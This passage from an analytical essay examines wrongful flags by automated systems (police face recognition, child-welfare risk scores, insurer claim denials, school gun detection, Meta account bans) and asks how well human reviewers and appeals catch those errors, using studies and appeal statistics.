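Trust also depends on how obvious a mistake is. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman) reports four experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after it made an error that even a novice could spot. Errors that were just as large but harder to notice reduced trust less, and a false match between two lookalikes is rarely blatant. People also avoided another person who made a blatant mistake, so they may not be holding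 machines to a special standard.

Another experiment shows that researchers can easily overestimate this effect. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants changed their minds in response to AI advice 10.7% of the time just after it had contradicted something they felt sure of, and 22.0% of the time otherwise. But after the analysis accounted for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point and could have been due to chance. Much of the original gap probably arose because stubborn participants ran into such contradictions more often and rarely changed their minds anyway.

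*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) supports the claim about distrust most directly. It tested people at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public, and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. About 45% of each group showed this aversion. But the study counted any failure to follow correct advice as aversion, so some of these people may have misjudged the case without distrusting algorithms. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and found no general preference for those written by humans.

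People also resist algorithms in their jobs. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied drivers on a large Asian ride-hailing platform, whose software recommends where to go for the next passenger. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that conflicted with their own experience of that place and time of day. A detective who has never heard of the man identified by a face match has no such experience to compare with the match.

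*When it really matters* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were less willing to use an algorithm for more important decisions, even though it clearly outperformed a human expert. If police officers behave the same way, they should be especially wary of a match that could lead to an arrest, and some no doubt are. But the suspect suffers the worst consequences of a wrongful arrest, so the decision may not feel as important to the officer.

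These studies suggest that distrust is about as common as trust, at least among people in experiments. That does little to help people who are wrongly flagged, because an officer who ignores a correct match in one case doesn't make up for a wrongful arrest in another.

### The people police find

Police forces point to the offenders they would otherwise have missed. According to *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a Home Office factsheet, live face recognition in London led to more than 1,300 arrests of wanted people between January 2024 and September 2025, and to more than 100 arrests from checks on whether registered sex offenders were obeying court conditions. One of the sex offenders arrested, David Cheneler, was walking with a six-year-old girl when the police spotted him, although a court had banned him from being alone with children. He was jailed for two years.

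The factsheet also describes successes from searches of stored photographs. Police chiefs say such searches identified 127 suspects after the riots of August 2024. Another search identified a man who then admitted burgling 79 properties. In South Wales, live cameras helped police find a missing 14-year-old girl at risk of sexual exploitation.

These are real benefits, but the figures don't show how large they are. Some of the 1,300 people would have been arrested anyway, at a traffic stop or at home. If half of them would have been, the cameras added 650 arrests. One man was wanted for two rapes and for an indecent assault committed in 2017, which suggests ordinary policing had failed to find him for some time. To estimate how many others were like him, researchers would have to compare similar areas, or similar periods, with and without the cameras. The Home Office was still evaluating the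 effect on crime when it published the factsheet in December 2025.

An arrest total also doesn't show how many of those arrested were guilty. Eurasia Review cites the Home Office's figure of 962 London arrests in the year to September 2025 and notes that it doesn't prove every match or arrest was justified. The factsheet gives the number of searches of the national database but not how many produced the right suspect.

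The strongest evidence of benefit also comes from a different use of the technology than the one that caused most of the known harm. London's figures come from live cameras, whose mistakes an officer can correct in the street, whereas the American wrongful arrests came from searches to identify an unknown suspect. London's results are therefore weak evidence that such searches can be trusted.

### Bad software or bad police work

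Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* argues that police are to blame for the wrongful arrests, since American law requires more than a face match for an arrest. The article suggests that the software is, if anything, too good at finding close lookalikes. The Home Office similarly argues in its factsheet that face recognition isn't automated decision-making, because officers always decide what to do with a match.

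A case in Florida supports this view. According to Biometric Update, a sex offender copied two photographs from another man's Facebook page and used them on a dating app, where he tried to lure an undercover officer he thought was a 13-year-old girl. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the photographs through the state's face search system and arrested the man they showed, a supermarket assistant manager. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of them a baby. The software had apparently identified the face correctly, but the police wrongly assumed that the man in the photographs had sent the messages, a mistake that perfect software would not have prevented.

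But rules protect people only if officers follow them. Suppose a system returns 1,000 innocent people as candidates, and a proper investigation would clear 95% of them. If officers always investigate, 50 innocent people remain under suspicion. If they investigate only half the time, 525 do, made up of the 500 nobody checked and 25 of the rest. More than ten times as many innocent people come to harm, even though the software is the same. The Washington Post examined detailed records from some departments and found that officers in most of them had skipped the checks at least once, so a realistic estimate of how well face recognition works has to include such lapses.

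Biometric Update says that algorithms are more predictable than people and less likely to skip a step. That is a good reason to design the system for users who sometimes skip steps. The agency that runs a face database could refuse to release a name until an officer has recorded other evidence connecting the suspect to the crime, or withdraw access from departments that break the rules. It is fair to blame the police, but the supplier and the database's owner are also responsible for misuse they can foresee.

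### Better software

Suppliers can also cite rapid progress. In its 2018 evaluation, NIST tested face recognition software on 26.6 million photographs. The best software failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010. The Federation of American Scientists gives a more recent rate of about one error in 1,000 attempts.

Britain is replacing the software behind its national database, which returned more false candidates for Black and Asian people. *Police use of facial recognition* says that the National Physical Laboratory has tested a replacement that can run at settings with no statistically significant bias. The change should spare many innocent people, especially Black and Asian people, from being wrongly flagged.

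The fall from 5% to 0.2%, however, is in the share of searches that missed a person who was in the database. For someone wrongly flagged, the relevant figure is how often the software returns a stranger when the right person is absent. Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to police work. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told The Washington Post that the software performs almost perfectly with clear pictures, but that nobody had independently tested it as police typically use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing from a list of candidates.

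Better software may also encourage police to use it more. If the error rate falls by 90% while the number of searches rises tenfold, the number of false matches stays the same. Biometric Update reports that police in Dallas have considered extending face searches to less serious crimes such as trespassing and parcel theft. An officer looking for a parcel thief will probably have less time to check a match than one investigating a murder.

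The remaining false positives may become harder to challenge. If half of all flags are wrong, a person who says the machine made a mistake sounds plausible. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, an official will usually be right to doubt the same claim. An innocent person then needs stronger evidence to be believed, though she has no more than before.

### One model, many users

Different people make different mistakes, and average accuracy doesn't capture this advantage of human judgement. Suppose ten employers each have a recruiter who wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If the recruiters' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is about one in 10 million. If all ten employers switch to the same classifier, which wrongly rejects only 10%, each employer's error rate halves, but one good applicant in ten is now rejected by all ten.

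In practice, recruiters share prejudices, so their mistakes are never fully independent and the contrast is less extreme. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that competing firms can make worse decisions overall when they adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any of the firms' own judgements.

Face recognition is open to the same problem. The 221 agencies that share the Florida database all rely on algorithms from one supplier, Idemia, according to Biometric Update. If a detective in one county gets the wrong man from a blurred image, a detective in another county who runs the same image will normally get him too. The second result looks like confirmation but adds no evidence. A detective who started from the witnesses, without seeing the match, might have suspected somebody else.

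A shared system has one advantage over many fallible people, because its owner can correct it for everyone at once. A stricter threshold in the Florida system would reduce false matches for all 221 agencies, while careless detectives would each need retraining.

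## Does a human reviewer catch false positives?

The Home Office defends police face recognition by saying that an officer always decides what to do with a match. That defence works only if officers notice when a match is wrong. Most policies on classifiers also rely on a person to check each flag before anyone acts on it.

The four views imply different results for a human reviewer. If people defer to machines, she will approve most false flags even when she has plenty of time. If institutions gain from treating flags as final, she will catch many more false flags once her employer gives her the time and the files. If errors are hard to see, she will be good at catching a false face match in the street but bad at catching a falsely flagged essay. If the systems are mostly right, she may do as much harm by rejecting correct flags as she prevents by rejecting false ones.

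To stop a false positive, a reviewer must be able to tell a wrong flag from a right one. She needs information the classifier didn't have, since otherwise she is only repeating its work, and enough time to use it. Other people must also follow her decision when she cancels the flag. If each of these four conditions held for 80% of false flags, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 41% (0.8⁴), and review would fail to stop the rest. In practice the conditions aren't independent, since a skilled reviewer needs less time, but the calculation shows how small weaknesses can combine to let most false flags through.

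### Telling a right match from a wrong one

The Australian Passport Office uses face recognition to catch people applying for a second passport under another name. The software compares the applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders and shows a staff member the most similar faces. If the staff member wrongly decides that one of them is the applicant, an innocent person comes under suspicion of fraud.

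White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well staff check the software's suggested matches. They used real passport photographs and lists of eight faces that the software had chosen from more than a million. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that none of the faces matched.

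The 24 passport staff who did such checks in their daily work were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for 48 untrained people. Answering "none of them" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraud. The staff had worked at the office for eight years on average, and those with longer service did no better. The size of the database made the task harder, as it does in police searches.

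Seven specialist examiners, who spend much of their working day comparing faces, did much better, at 69.1%. They missed the right person about as often as everybody else but were less likely to pick a wrong one, which is the mistake that matters for false positives. With only seven examiners, the study can't show whether they did better because of training or because the job had attracted or kept people with a talent for faces. Individual scores among all the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, so an employer could gain a lot by testing people before giving them this work.

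Results were also poor when passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports that the officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

Seeing a machine's answer can make the reviewer's job harder still. In the experiments in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, participants judged labeled pairs of faces. When the label gave no answer, they correctly rejected between 40% and 69% of the pairs that showed two different people, depending on the experiment. They generally did worse when the label was wrong. This matters for people who review flags because they always see the machine's answer.

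Phillips and colleagues (2018) reported more encouraging results in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*. Professional examiners had up to three months to rate 20 difficult pairs of faces with their own tools and methods. Averaging one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm gave more accurate results than averaging two examiners' ratings. The examiners had not seen the algorithm's ratings, so those ratings could not have influenced their mistakes. A police force could easily do the same by having the reviewer record her judgement before she sees the score.

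### Information the classifier did not have

The passport staff had only the photographs that the software had already compared. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had much more information, and a fault in their computer system showed how they used it.

The county's call screeners answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each case from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down. The county later discovered that some data had reached the tool incorrectly, often as zeros, so screeners had seen the wrong score for some cases. Deliberately showing them false scores would have been unethical.

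In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction and compared them with staff's decisions. Of the cases marked mandatory, staff sent 66% for investigation, but they sent only 57% of those that the tool had marked by mistake. They could therefore tell some of the wrong flags from the right ones, even though they had to go to a supervisor to reject a flag.

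Still, more than half of the wrongly marked families faced an investigation, compared with about 45% of all families in the study. Not all of those investigations were mistakes, because a call can be alarming for reasons that don't appear in any public record. The recalculated score is also still an estimate of risk, though a better one.

Staff were much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, which can lead to people being wrongly flagged. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Their correction for scores that were too high was clear only in the top band. One possible reason for the difference is that a worker who doubts a low score can find evidence against it, such as an old report of abuse, but to doubt a high score they have to notice that such evidence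 is missing.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still consult the call and the correct records, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. They don't know whether people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would do as well. If newer staff do worse, an agency's human check could weaken over the years even if its rules stay the same.

Other reviewers could have similar advantages. A teacher can ask a student to explain her argument, and a detective can find out where a suspect was on the day of the crime. But these checks don't help if the institution's reviewers only look again at the same essay or photograph.

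### Advice that suits the reviewer

A reviewer who rejects some flags may be rejecting the wrong ones. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people follow an algorithm blindly or follow it when it suits their prejudices. Participants chose which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other evidence that contradicted it.

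In all of the experiments, including one with 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow advice attributed to an algorithm than advice attributed to an expert. That doesn't mean they resisted bad advice. Howard and colleagues also found that attributing labels on faces to an algorithm gave the labels no extra influence.

In the second experiment, 904 members of the public were more likely to follow advice against a teacher when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the childcare-benefit scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

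The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Some got advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. Participants followed the advice of both systems equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

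It is hard for human reviewers to spot a biased rejection when they look at one case at a time. A loan officer who sees the system reject a woman with a moderate income can't tell whether it would have accepted a man with the same income. She would have to compare many decisions, which is an auditor's job.

### 1.2 seconds a claim

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a 2023 ProPublica article by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, describes how doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, reviewed claims flagged by a program called PxDx. The program compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it, and the doctors signed off on denying claims that didn't match. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said the doctors could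 submit 50 denials at a time without opening the patients' files.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for those two months. That difference in labor is enough to explain why an insurer would prefer 1.2-second reviews, even without automation bias.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says PxDx is a simple sorting tool that uses no artificial intelligence, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. If that description is right, PxDx belongs with the fixed rules used in Michigan and Australia, and the case is not evidence of how accurate classifiers are. It is still good evidence about reviewers, because a doctor's signature on a denial implies a medical judgement, and nobody can make one in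 1.2 seconds. The figure doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong, and many may have been correct, but the doctors had no way of knowing which.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a human check at a Maryland school system caught a false positive within two minutes, but armed police still came. Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, a system that searches camera images for guns. That evening it raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating a packet of crisps and was waiting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice.

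The first human check missed the error, but the second caught it. Omnilert's staff looked at the image, thought it closely resembled a gun, and passed it to the school system, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and two school safety officials and a police liaison had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Under the school system's rules, nobody should take further action on a cancelled alert.

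At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local station. The first officers arrived at 7:23. They pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him.

According to The Baltimore Banner, a report by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education said the principal opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the picture of the student's hand, which could have led her to overlook the text message cancelling the alert. She told investigators she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. School officials said administrators had been trained on the system but produced no attendance records to prove it. The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff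 read them in Omnilert's app so that everyone sees the same thing.

WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* adds that, according to the report, the school system loses control of an alert once police are involved. The investigators found no racial bias in the software. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part. He also asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no one can determine by testing the software.

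Four students sued in November 2026, and no court has yet ruled on their claims. They allege that the officials who cancelled the alert recognised the object as a packet of crisps, and that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot more than ten minutes later (IBTimes UK, *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*). They also claim that the police who came had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns (WMAR-2 News, *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*). Their lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation and questions whether she had the authority to do so.

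According to the inspector general, she didn't knowingly overrule anyone. The reviewers had the authority to cancel the alert, but cancelling it only sent another message to the same phones and left the picture of the supposed gun in place. Omnilert told WMAR that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. The company or the school system could make that more likely by having the cancellation replace the picture, so that anyone who opened the alert would first see that it had been cancelled.

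The case also shows how easily people misread figures about flags. According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the lawsuit says the inspector general's report found that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. The Baltimore Banner says only that fewer than 1% of alerts required staff to call the police. An alert that doesn't require a call to the police could still be correct, for example if a camera detects the gun of a police officer visiting the school. Even so, the precision is probably very low, and the reviewers must have been cancelling false alerts routinely.

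### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

After the incident, the superintendent at the time defended the system, saying it had worked as intended by raising an alert for people to check, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. The company said much the same.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, since the evidence suggests that they can't reliably judge an algorithm's advice or correct its mistakes. The policies then do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When the system goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was meant to catch the error, as Elish describes in her work on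 moral crumple zones.

Human review can catch mistakes and still leave people worse off if it leads an agency to screen more people. Suppose an agency's classifier wrongly flags 1,000 people a year and reviewers catch 40% of the mistakes, so 600 people are harmed. If the agency then screens twice as many people because it trusts the reviewers, the classifier wrongly flags 2,000 and 1,200 are harmed, more than the 1,000 who would have been harmed with no reviewers and the original amount of screening. If reviewers catch a share r of the false flags, the benefit disappears once the agency multiplies the number of people it screens by 1/(1 − r). Green's argument therefore depends on how much human oversight encourages agencies to adopt or expand these systems, which nobody has measured.

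The best evidence that human review helps comes from Allegheny County, where staff caught a substantial share of the wrong flags in real cases. A fully automatic system would have sent all of those families for investigation. Officers in Perth did better still and arrested nobody over a false alert. Removing the reviewer would also leave the classifier in place. When Michigan's unemployment agency let its computer make fraud findings alone, it went on accusing people, and most of the findings were wrong.

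The reply shows that Green's first claim is too broad if it covers all reviewers. It weakens his criticism of the policies much less, because under a rule that merely requires a person to be present, Cigna's doctors and Allegheny's call staff count as equally good safeguards. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then to submit that evidence to democratic review. An agency whose reviewers catch mistakes should have little trouble meeting the first requirement if someone has tested them.

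### A trial with planted errors

An organization can test its reviewers by putting flags known to be false into their ordinary work and counting how many they approve. White and colleagues suggested something similar for passport offices, where researchers could insert known matches into the lists that staff review. Airports already do this with baggage screeners. Their X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag and display a notice afterwards that it was a test.

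A police force could test the people who review its face searches by photographing volunteers who are not in its database, using a security camera, and running the pictures through the software. Every candidate the software returned would be wrong. The force would mix these results with real searches and send them to its usual reviewers, and a supervisor who knew which were planted would step in before anybody contacted a suspect. A university could run the same test using essays that students wrote before chatbots were widely available and that its detector wrongly flags.

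The trial would also have to include flags known to be correct, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every flag would get a perfect score. The planted errors would have to be about as rare as real ones. White and colleagues cite laboratory work in which people checking identity documents missed more mismatches when only 10% of the pairs were mismatched, so a trial in which half of the flags were false would probably make reviewers look better than they are.

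With 400 planted false flags, a catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The force could then vary the conditions at random, so that some reviewers get two minutes and others twenty, only some see the score, and only some see where the suspect lives and works. If reviewers with plenty of time and good records still approved most of the false flags, the first view would be right about why false positives survive, and hiring more reviewers would waste money. If they caught far more than the other reviewers did, the fault would lie mainly with employers who had not given reviewers the time or the records.

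Nobody should test a child abuse hotline with invented reports, because a false report takes staff away from real ones. A trial that ends with the reviewer's decision would also have missed the failure at Kenwood High School, where reviewers correctly cancelled an alert but the police came anyway. To test for that, the school system would have to warn the police and then run a drill in which staff cancel an alert and check whether anyone still calls the police about it.

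## Do appeals find and correct the errors?

When a reviewer approves a false flag, the person it concerns has to get it corrected, usually by appealing. Companies and agencies publish figures on these appeals, and both they and their critics misread them. A low appeal rate doesn't show that people accept a company's decisions, though the company may claim it does. Critics may claim that most of the company's decisions are wrong because it reverses most of those appealed, but that doesn't follow either.

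### What appeal figures can show

Suppose people appeal a share a of all flags, and reviewers overturn a share o of those. If the reviewers always get the answer right, a × o of all flags were wrong and had to be reversed. Nobody has checked the remaining 1 − a. At one extreme all of those flags were right, and at the other all of them were wrong, so:

a·o ≤ share of flags that are wrong ≤ a·o + (1 − a)

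If people appeal 10% of flags and reviewers overturn 80% of those, the true share of wrong flags could be anything from 8% to 98%.

Appeal figures don't measure how many undisputed flags were wrong. An agency might raise 10,000 flags, receive 1,000 appeals and overturn 800. It would publish the same figures whether the 9,000 people who didn't appeal had all knowingly broken the rules or were all innocent and never opened the letter. Only a random audit of the undisputed flags could distinguish these cases.

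The gap between the two limits is 1 − a, so it widens as fewer people appeal. A manager who cites a low appeal rate as a sign of accuracy is mistaken, because a low rate makes the agency's error rate impossible to know.

A high overturn rate is just as easy to misread, because the people who appeal may have unusually strong cases. The rate can also fall while an appeals system improves. If an agency makes appealing easier, it might go from 100 appeals with 80 reversals to 2,000 appeals with 600 reversals. Its overturn rate would drop from 80% to 30%, but it would correct 600 mistakes instead of 80.

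The limits also depend on the reviewers being right. If they reject some appeals from innocent people, the upper limit rises to 100%. In an extreme case, the appeal runs the same classifier on the same picture and gets the same answer. The overturn rate would then be zero, and a company could present that as proof that it never makes mistakes.

### Refusals of medical care

American health insurers have published both numbers used in the formula. Medicare Advantage is the privately run form of Medicare, the US health programme for older and disabled people, and its insurers require doctors to get approval before giving some treatments. Many of their refusals don't involve a classifier, and the published figures don't separate the ones that do, so the figures are evidence about appeals but not about the software.

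Insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those. That is about 380,000 reversals, compared with about 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed.

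The pattern varies with the type of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports the health department inspector general's findings on patients who need further care after a hospital stay. The table shows the formula's result for each type of care if every reversal counts as a mistake by the insurer.

| Refused care | Appealed | Overturned | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
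|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

The overturn rate for refusals of nursing care is more than twice the rate for refusals of long-term hospital care. But the lowest possible shares of refusals that were wrong are much closer, at 17% for nursing care and 13% for long-term hospital care.

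Some reversals may not be corrections. A doctor may have supplied a missing document only on appeal, in which case the first refusal was reasonable. KFF also points out that if an insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there would hurt the plan's published quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore refuse freely and reverse any refusal that is appealed.

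In 2025, the latest year with figures, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of the non-urgent refusals that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). This doesn't show that appeals became less successful after 2024, because the new figures leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers. Insurers' new public reports also don't have to include the number of appeals received, so an insurer that reports overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

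Overturn rates were lower in two other programmes that private insurers run: 47% in Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act. Neither programme automatically sends rejected appeals to an outside reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers review their own refusals more carefully, which would fit the incentive account. But UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed refusals in Medicaid without automatic outside review, so other factors must also affect overturn rates.

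### Accounts closed for child exploitation

In 2025 and early 2026, many people said that Meta had closed their Facebook and Instagram accounts after falsely accusing them of sexually exploiting children. One was Cambree Buschmann, a high school senior in Maryland who mostly posted her artwork. According to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*, Meta told her it would permanently delete her information and "You cannot request another review of this decision". Meta also closed her mother's linked accounts. Both tried the online appeals process but never reached a person. Buschmann said she wished Meta had shown her some evidence.

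Another Maryland teenager lost an Instagram account devoted to her dogs. Meta restored it and told her family "We got this wrong", but only after the television station WJZ got involved.

Boston 25 News found a case in which Meta's ordinary process restored an account. Rachel Froio, who owns a restaurant in Massachusetts, lost her account after posting a video of her staff with the words "love these kids". She followed Meta's prompts and had it back within a few days. Linda O'Connor, a great-grandmother, also lost her account and suspects the cause was a photograph of her with a baby in the family. A Meta representative called her after the station asked about her account, but days later she was still waiting to get back in.

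Reporters mostly hear from people whose appeals failed, so these stories can't show how often appeals succeed. A guilty person would also deny posting anything wrong, and Meta confirmed its mistake in only some of the cases. But these cases are much easier to check than a flagged essay. If O'Connor is right about the photograph, anyone who looked at it could have seen it was innocent.

Meta says that its AI now helps it avoid closing accounts by mistake better than ever, and that its appeals process is now faster and has fewer steps. Both claims could be true while thousands of people remain wrongly banned. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the company removed 377,837 posts in the European Union for child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity in the first half of 2025, 77% of them automatically. If 1% of all these removals were mistakes, Meta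 wrongly removed about 3,800 posts in six months on one platform in one region.

The automatic removals rest on evidence of very different quality. Some of Meta's software looks for copies of pictures that Meta has already found to break its rules, and a close match to a known abuse image is strong evidence. Meta also uses classifiers on pictures that nobody has reviewed, and the classifiers are more likely to mistake a family photograph for abuse. A user whose notice mentions only "child exploitation" can't tell which kind of evidence Meta has.

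A false positive can also have consequences outside the platform. Meta warns users that it reports child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. Meta sent more than half of the 20.5 million reports the centre received in 2024, according to CBS News. An investigator testified in a New Mexico trial that false reports from Meta's AI were taking up time needed to find real abusers.

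### What the Oversight Board found

Meta created and funds the Oversight Board, which reviews some of its decisions about posts. In June 2026 the Board published its first decision on a permanently closed account. The account's owner had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that Meta was right to ban him, so the case was not a false positive.

When the Oversight Board asked for public comments, it received more than 750, largely from people who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought it had made a mistake. According to the Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), many said Meta had accused them of posting child exploitation material when they had never posted anything like it, and some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board calls these reports anecdotal, and the commenters were self-selected,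 so the comments don't establish an error rate.

The Board concluded that an appeal is not effective if it repeats the automated process that made the decision. It wants users to be able to explain in writing why a decision is wrong and people to review borderline cases first, especially where a single violation can end an account. Similarly, the European Commission has preliminarily found that appeals on Facebook and Instagram don't appear to let users submit explanations or evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta disputes that it has broken the law.

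Meta reviewed the threats against the journalist only after she complained to employees she knew, and the Board noted that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. Missing a real threat is a different error from wrongly banning the teenager with the dog account, but Meta corrected both only after someone bypassed the normal channels.

The Board could do little for the people who wrote to it. Its rules don't allow it to hear users' appeals about closed accounts, and it considered the bullseye case because Meta had referred it. Because the case was a pilot, the Board set out principles for the industry and made no formal recommendations to Meta.

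### Complaints in the European Union

Users in the European Union have more ways to appeal. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, they can complain to the platform for free. Under Article 21, they can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, though the platform doesn't have to follow the body's decision.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions through the first route since the law took effect, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome.

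The companies reversed 17.7 million decisions in six months, more than any court could, which supports the view that institutions do correct their mistakes. But the reversal rates, which range from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, don't show which company makes the most mistakes. YouTube may be more accurate than the others, receive more hopeless complaints, or review complaints less carefully. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and reported no outcomes for them.

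Very few people go on to an independent body. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the same six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision. Many of these losses probably happened because a platform didn't supply the evidence, so the figure isn't good evidence that the platforms' own reviewers are nearly always wrong.

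Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, and 88% went against the platform, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 7,378 of them, the centre found for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the post or other material in dispute. It examined the material in the other 2,907 and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them.

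Even that 59% comes mostly from cases that didn't involve false positives. In more than 2,100 of them, a user had complained that a platform left up something harmful, and the centre agreed with the user 63% of the time. When users complained that a platform had wrongly removed their posts, it agreed in 52% of nearly 600 cases. For suspended accounts, the category closest to a wrongly banned user's situation, the figure was 35%, well under half of the headline 88%. That figure comes from only a small sample of fewer than 150 cases, which may not be typical.

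The sample is tiny because platforms rarely send the evidence. People asked the centre to review more than 14,000 suspensions, and over 5,000 of those requests were within its remit. Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. The centre says platforms sometimes claim they can't find the content, even when the user has given all the details the platforms agreed were necessary. YouTube gave a different reason in 2025, saying the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, according to Black Belt News Network. YouTube has since sent some content.

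A user who wins by default may gain nothing. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares reports from five of the independent bodies. TikTok ended up handling the disputed content as one of these bodies, User Rights, recommended in almost 90% of cases, but Meta did so in only about 13%. Some of the paper's authors work for User Rights, which has an interest in people bringing disputes because the platforms pay the costs. But User Rights is also well placed to know whether platforms follow its decisions.

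Appeals Centre Europe would not accept a dispute from somebody in Buschmann's position, because it excludes disputes about child sexual abuse material. It also excludes disputes about hacked accounts.

### Who does not appeal

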